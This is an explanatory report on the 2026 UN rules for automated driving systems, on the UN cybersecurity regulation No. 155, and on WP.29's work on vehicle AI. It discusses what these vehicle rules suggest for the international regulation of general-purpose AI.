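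A taxi turns right and hits a cyclist. It stops, and the company reports the crash to the authority. Investigators read the DSSAD through an electronic interface. The data must be in a standard format and protected against tampering, and the company must help interpret them. The data show that the system was driving and had lost sight of the cyclist behind a van. The company adds the situation to its simulations, changes the software and revises the safety case.

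According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the reporting rules would not require a manufacturer to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, such as just beyond a blind bend. In July the drafters left part of this problem, stops that contribute to a later collision, for the next phase of work.

### Adopted, but only partly in force

On 24 June 2026 the parties to the two treaties adopted both texts. The vote established the GTR as No. 26. The GTR does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

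The UN Regulation is still a draft, although WP.29 already refers to it as No. 185 in its papers. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, which doesn't fit this procedure. The Straits Times correctly gave January 2027.

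The regulation could take effect before its guidance is adopted. GRVA sent the Guidance and Interpretation Document to WP.29 for discussion at the session of 17 to 20 November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document explains what evidence would satisfy each requirement but creates no obligations. Since October, a separate workshop has let authorities and manufacturers compare how they apply the rules. The group planning the next amendments meets in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and must deliver its final drafts by January 2029.

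### National uptake

CTV News reported that manufacturers had feared a car developed for one market would be shut out of others. How much the new rules reduce that risk depends on whether and how each country applies them.

Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, predicts that the EU will soon add the UN Regulation to its type-approval law. That could raise the EU's formal safety standard. The EU's 2022 regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The UN Regulation uses a competent and careful driver as the comparison, which is a stricter test because human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted.

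Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent driver as its benchmark. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had consulted on this standard and two others: a driver who causes no crash through their own fault, and the average human driver. Some respondents considered all three too low. The law also requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to answer for the car. According to a UK government paper, this may be the manufacturer, a software company or a joint venture, and it must have the reputation and financial standing for the role.

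The United States asked for public comments in January 2026, in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It can't have voted against the GTR in June, since one opposing vote would have defeated it, and in Xinhua, Guichard lists it among the markets that endorsed the text. Sidley still considers it almost certain that the country won't copy the GTR into its own regulations. American law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective, and "free of unreasonable risk" is hard to turn into such a standard. NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include the safety case and safety management systems, and comments are open until July 2027.

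China is preparing a mandatory national standard that goes further than the GTR. In June, 刘 (2026) reported in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* that the industry ministry had finished drafting the standard and was seeking its approval. The draft covers the core of the GTR, adds more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, and introduces uniform test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft also strengthens the rules on training users, to prevent misuse.

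### Old rules and the right to drive

Existing vehicle regulations were not written with automation in mind, so they are hard to apply to a taxi without a steering wheel. They cover mirrors, dashboard symbols, speedometers, brakes and the driver's forward view. Some of these rules make no sense when nobody is driving, but others, such as those on brakes, remain essential.

Expert groups reviewed the existing regulations and submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WP.29 adopted amendments to roughly 90 regulations along with the new rules. The amendments clarify how requirements apply when a system drives and how to test a car with no controls for a test driver. Some work on crash protection remains, and urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own vehicle categories.

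Type approval lets the company sell its taxi, but traffic law determines whether the taxi may operate on the street without a driver. Another UN body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), is responsible for the international traffic conventions. The Vienna Convention of 1968 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, its Article 34 bis has treated an automated driving system as meeting this requirement if the system complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its use. This provision applies only within the territory of a country that has such a law. The older Geneva Convention of 1949, which still applies to the United States and Japan, has no equivalent article.

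Our Hamburg company therefore also needs a German permit for its operating area. Another country that applies the UN Regulation would have to accept the type approval, but could still forbid the taxis to drive themselves on its roads. In March 2026 the manufacturers' organisation OICA asked for more harmonisation of the rules on use, which are now the most likely obstacle for a company that already has type approval.

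The two bodies' work also overlaps. Japan wants cars to show a special lamp while they drive themselves, and cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents favoured an external signal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the proposed turquoise colour and suggested asking WP.1.

### Is the standard too vague?

The main criticism of the new rules is that they leave too much to judgement. The requirement "shall not cause a collision" includes no number for engineers to design to, and manufacturers supply most of the evidence. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

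The drafters deliberately relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026. A fixed test soon becomes outdated and may favour one technology over another. AAMVA, which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing in American states, supported this approach in its comment to NHTSA for focusing on what the system must achieve rather than on its design.

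This argument is strong against relying only on fixed tests but weaker against having any. A short list of compulsory scenarios would not prove that a car is safe, but it would catch some unsafe cars and give every authority the same minimum standard. China, which helped lead the drafting, evidently considers the two approaches compatible, since its national standard adds common scenarios to the five-pillar method.

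The drafters' case also depends heavily on what happens after approval. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" and sees operational experience as the true test. It also insists that users should not become responsible while the system is driving. Part of the comment from Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, covers the data and reporting needed for credible oversight. If manufacturers report late or describe events too favourably, regulators lose the main check on an optimistic safety case.

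Some of the vagueness comes from unfinished drafting. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in the UN Regulation that had no matching assessment, and assessments that had no matching requirement. These mismatches may result from the years when FRAV and VMAD worked separately, and the next round of amendments can fix them.

Mutual recognition is the harder problem. In its comments on draft EU rules, ETSC objected to relying on an audit alone to show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws, and wanted tests on that country's roads. In January, Switzerland asked GRVA whether the UN Regulation's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient authority, and other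 countries would have to rely on its judgement. They could still ban a product that breaches the technical requirements, but a breach is much harder to prove when the requirement contains no number.

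## Vehicle regulation as a model for regulating AI, 2018 to 2026

WP.29 had already faced the problem of lenient authorities with Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity. Under that regulation too, authorities judge a company's processes and evidence instead of measuring a part. A writer in a Stanford journal drew a lesson for governing AI from the same regulation.

### The cybersecurity task force

Modern cars exchange data with phones, garage equipment and their makers' servers, and a hacker can use the same connections. According to a presentation by Guichard, work began in November 2016 on a task force covering cybersecurity and over-the-air updates, which deliver new software to a car by radio instead of in a workshop.

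*Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues* (Shields, 2017) reports that the group first met on 21 December 2016 and then about every two months. A British official and a Japanese official led it. China, Russia, South Korea, the United States and European countries took part, as did the trade bodies of the carmakers and their suppliers. By August 2017 the group had identified the main threats and was developing 18 countermeasures.

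The British co-chair told GRVA in June 2019 that the group was not trying to specify technical solutions, according to UNECE's *Overview of the recommendations on cyber security* (2019). This was sensible because cars stay on the road for many years, and an encryption method fixed in 2020 could be useless before the last cars using it are scrapped. A year later, 42 parties voted for No. 155, one abstained and none voted against it, according to UNECE's *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2020).

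### An audited management system

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a certificate for the manufacturer as well as an approval for each vehicle type. To get the certificate, the manufacturer must show that it has a cybersecurity management system, with processes for finding, assessing and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of the type is no longer in use.

Suppose an app lets owners unlock their cars through the manufacturer's server. An annex to the regulation lists threats to such servers, including an employee who abuses access rights and an intruder who breaks in over the internet. The manufacturer must assess these threats for the model and look for any others. It must then apply the relevant countermeasures from the annex, or a suitable alternative, and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks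 rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a listed threat or supplied too little information.

The manufacturer's certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements. At least once a year, the manufacturer reports new attacks and confirms that its protection still works.

No. 155 also has a partial safeguard against lenient authorities. An authority must upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If they can't settle a disagreement, GRVA agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. The safeguard works only if the other authorities have the time and staff to read the uploads.

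Duties that continue after production ends are harder to enforce, because the threat of withdrawing an approval is much weaker once a company has stopped building the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to GRVA for guidance on the legal basis for these duties and on which authority they concern.

Regulation No. 156 applies a similar approach to software updates. According to Traficom's *Ajoneuvojen kyberturvallisuuden ja ohjelmistopäivityksien E-säännöt* (2020), a car must restore the previous version if an over-the-air update fails, and may start an update only if it has enough power to complete it. It must also notify the user about each update and carry a protected software identification number that others can read.

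### Cars withdrawn from sale

The EU made No. 155 compulsory for new vehicle types from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024. Hogg (2024) reports in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* that Volkswagen stopped selling the Up and the Transporter T6.1 van, and Porsche withdrew the petrol-engined 718 Cayman and Boxster, because adapting the old electronics would have cost too much. Porsche also withdrew its best-selling model, the petrol Macan, Auto Express reported. These cars were withdrawn even though the regulation had an easier route for older designs, whose makers could show that they had adequately considered cybersecurity during development.

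Porsche kept selling the same models in Britain, according to Autocar's *UK keeps Porsches as EU cyber rules come in* (2024), although a British official had co-chaired the task force. Applying a UN Regulation does not require a country to ban cars that lack an approval, and the ban came from EU law. The cybersecurity rules therefore had their effect because a large market made a common technical text compulsory, and an AI agreement modelled on them would need both such a text and such a market.

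### The Stanford argument

*Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, a 2024 article in the *Stanford International Policy Review*, presents No. 155 as an example for AI. Its author was South Korea's alternate representative in UN cybersecurity talks in 2021 and 2022. Those talks began in 1998 to settle how states should behave in cyberspace. According to the author, it took until 2015 to establish that international law applies there. A round of talks failed in 2017, and the process then split in two because the United States preferred a small expert group and Russia wanted all UN members involved. After the war in Ukraine began in 2022, delegates could hardly agree on administrative reports.

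Meanwhile WP.29 produced a binding rule without much publicity. The article concludes that governments should put more effort into updating existing rules for AI, one field at a time, than into building a comprehensive framework. It calls this "minimum viable progress", after the startup practice of releasing a small first product and improving it. The task force has worked this way. At its 37th session, in April 2026, it discussed subjects including amendments on the remote operation of automated vehicles, according to UNECE's *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

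Some of the article's evidence is weaker than it looks. The author dates the vehicle talks from 2018, but the task force had been meeting since 2016, so the work took three and a half years instead of two. The article also cites adoption by Japan and South Korea as evidence that the rule spread beyond its makers, because neither country belongs to UNECE. But both had belonged to the 1958 Agreement for well over a decade, and a Japanese official co-chaired the drafting.

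South Korea is a better example for the author. When it joined the treaty, it declared itself bound by none of the regulations, according to the United Nations treaty record. GlobalAutoRegs' *Republic of Korea* calls the country's acceptance "nominal" because it has no type approval and does not recognise foreign approvals. Yet South Korea announced in 2020 that it would adopt the cybersecurity rules, according to Maéva EB's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity and Software Updates for Connected Vehicles*. Its carmakers export to Europe and had to meet the rules there anyway.

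A deeper difficulty is that the two negotiations asked governments for different things. An agreement in the UN talks would have restricted what the governments that signed it could do to other states. No. 155 restricts carmakers, and governments give up no weapons by requiring cars to resist hacking. WP.29 may have succeeded because its subject was easier, rather than because its method was better. The author acknowledges that the two bodies had different missions, and expects governments to compromise even less on AI than on cybersecurity because they see AI as critical to their competitiveness. The lesson therefore applies best to AI in products, where governments mostly want the same thing.

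Proposals for an international AI institution more often name the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model than WP.29. The Stanford author likewise says earlier studies drew on civil aviation, financial transactions and nuclear research. One attraction of the better-known bodies is that they check on governments. The nuclear agency inspects sites and the aviation organisation audits national regulators, whereas WP.29 has no inspectors of its own.

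### AI inside the car

WP.29 has also dealt with AI directly, though only in vehicles. In June 2018 its secretariat presented a discussion paper on the subject. The paper's opening, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Paper on artificial intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018), recalls public warnings about AI and science fiction about superintelligences that defy human wishes. It then names two matters that WP.29 might handle: distraction by the car's controls and displays, and the performance of automated vehicles. WP.29 welcomed the paper and referred it to a task force on vehicle testing, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018).

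GRVA worked on artificial intelligence in vehicles from December 2020, held two workshops and drafted a resolution. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that when WP.29 discussed the draft in November 2023, Germany wanted the draft's definitions to have official status, while Canada thought more discussion was necessary. In June 2024 WP.29 adopted the resulting text under the title "Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the text recommends that software updates from AI not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification, which would be hard to reconcile with a car that kept learning by itself after approval.

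The UK Department for Transport's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) pointed out that regulations on brakes, steering and driver assistance require a functional safety assessment, but UNECE had no framework for assessing AI in such systems. An assessor of conventional software can trace a braking decision to a written requirement and the code that carries it out, but there may be no such code if a neural network has learned to brake from millions of video clips.

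In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed an informal group on AI, and WP.29 created it with support from China, the EU, the United States and others. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU's representative insisted that the group's guidance should not prejudge whether binding rules were necessary. Officials from Britain, Japan and the United States chair the group. Its draft reference document of May 2026 sorts the risks into six categories.

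| Category | Risks named in the draft | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Poor documentation and governance | Nobody can tell which data trained the version on sale |
| Specification | Wrong definition of the intended use | A system designed for motorways runs on country roads |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | A sticker on a stop sign hides it from the system |
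| Data | Poisoned data, conditions unlike those in training | A system trained in California meets Finnish snow |
| Verification and validation | Too few situations tested | No test includes a wheelchair user at night |
| Operation | A changing world, failures that go unnoticed | Electric scooters spread after the training data were collected |

The draft describes ways to manage each risk, taken from ISO standards, research, Regulations Nos. 155 and 156 and other sources, but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In July 2026 the group's chairs backed a restructuring that would separate the core concepts from their implementation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is now due in June 2027, nine years after the first paper.

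### The EU AI Act and vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves the AI in vehicles largely to type-approval law rather than regulating it directly. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this division. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval. One of these articles is new and lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions. Most of the others amend the older laws.

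The amendment to vehicle law covers AI that serves as a safety component, such as a network that detects pedestrians. Under the AI Act, when the Commission writes detailed rules for such components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters like training data, record-keeping and human oversight, which is a much weaker duty than applying them. In a recital, EU lawmakers added that the Commission should not interfere with the existing system of approval and enforcement, so the carmaker continues to deal with its vehicle authority.

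This arrangement fits the Stanford author's advice to start from the field in which people use AI. But the AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which have no single industry regulator because they can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

### From cars to general-purpose AI

Carmakers want mutual recognition because one approval opens dozens of markets. AI developers have less to gain, since in most countries they can release a chatbot without approval. A treaty could give them easier access only after several large markets had put up barriers. Vehicle regulation developed in that order, with countries setting their own rules before the 1958 Agreement made it easier to trade despite them.

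WP.29's ability to bring rivals together is more impressive. American and Chinese officials have worked on its AI guidance and driverless rules while their countries compete over the technology. But both countries give up little by taking part, because No. 155 binds neither of them and both may decline to adopt a GTR. Their work shows that rivals can write technical rules together, but not that they would accept limits they dislike.

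The safety case is probably the most useful part of vehicle regulation to borrow for AI, since a fixed list of tests is as inadequate for a language model as for a robotaxi. But a safety case for a robotaxi in Hamburg is manageable because the vehicle keeps to known streets and low speeds, whereas a general-purpose model has no operational design domain. Within an hour it may draft a contract, advise on medication and operate somebody's computer.

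One answer is to narrow what each safety case covers. A hospital's supplier could make a case for a single medical use, though this would reveal little about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A developer could also make a case about a single danger, such as help with biological weapons. Regulation No. 155 already works much like this, because cyberattacks aren't limited to particular roads or weather. It starts from a list of threats and requires the company to search for new ones, which makes it a better precedent for general-purpose AI than the driving rules.

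Approval before sale also misses some important AI models. A prototype car kept in a factory endangers almost nobody, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months, giving it access to the company's code and networks, and perhaps never sell it. The audit under No. 155 covers development, but manufacturers submit to it only because they want to sell cars. A rule for internal models would need a different trigger, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

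Rules for AI would also be harder to enforce. EU authorities can refuse to register a car that breaks the rules, whereas people access AI models over the internet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies.

### Leaving the frontier to faster partners

WP.29 adopted its general rules on automated driving seven years after the Framework Document and about twelve years after its experts began discussing automation. Regulation No. 155 took three and a half years, and AI developers replace their best models several times in a period that long.

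In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi examined the same difficulty at the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and ITU. They interviewed 50 experts, using bias in language models as their case. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. Interviewees pointed out that a certificate for a model could soon lose its value because developers keep changing their models, and that certifying the organisation might work better. No. 155 requires both a certificate for the company and an approval for the vehicle.

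Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the established standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, on which experts largely agree, and concentrate on procedures and management practices. They would leave "leading-edge" work, such as new ways to test models, to government AI safety institutes and industry groups that can move faster. The standards bodies would form partnerships with these institutes and groups.

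The drawback of the faster groups is that they work more closely with AI companies and give fewer outsiders a say. Interviewees complained that even in the slow bodies, large technology companies placed experts on several national committees at once. A government institute would be a safer partner than an industry group for tests that decide whether a company may release its product.

The Oxford study deals mostly with voluntary standards. One of its main findings is that few companies adopt them, which applies less to WP.29. Interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from standards work because they had little reason to attend. Carmakers, by contrast, attend meetings in Geneva because they cannot sell cars in much of the world without approval. Binding vehicle rules already leave some technical detail to other bodies. For example, a manufacturer can use ISO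 standards to support its safety case.

An AI treaty could similarly set lasting duties to undergo audits and report incidents, while safety institutes revise the tests every few months. Somebody would still have to decide which test results are good enough. If each national authority decided for itself, the others would need a procedure for challenging its criteria, like the one in Regulation No. 155.
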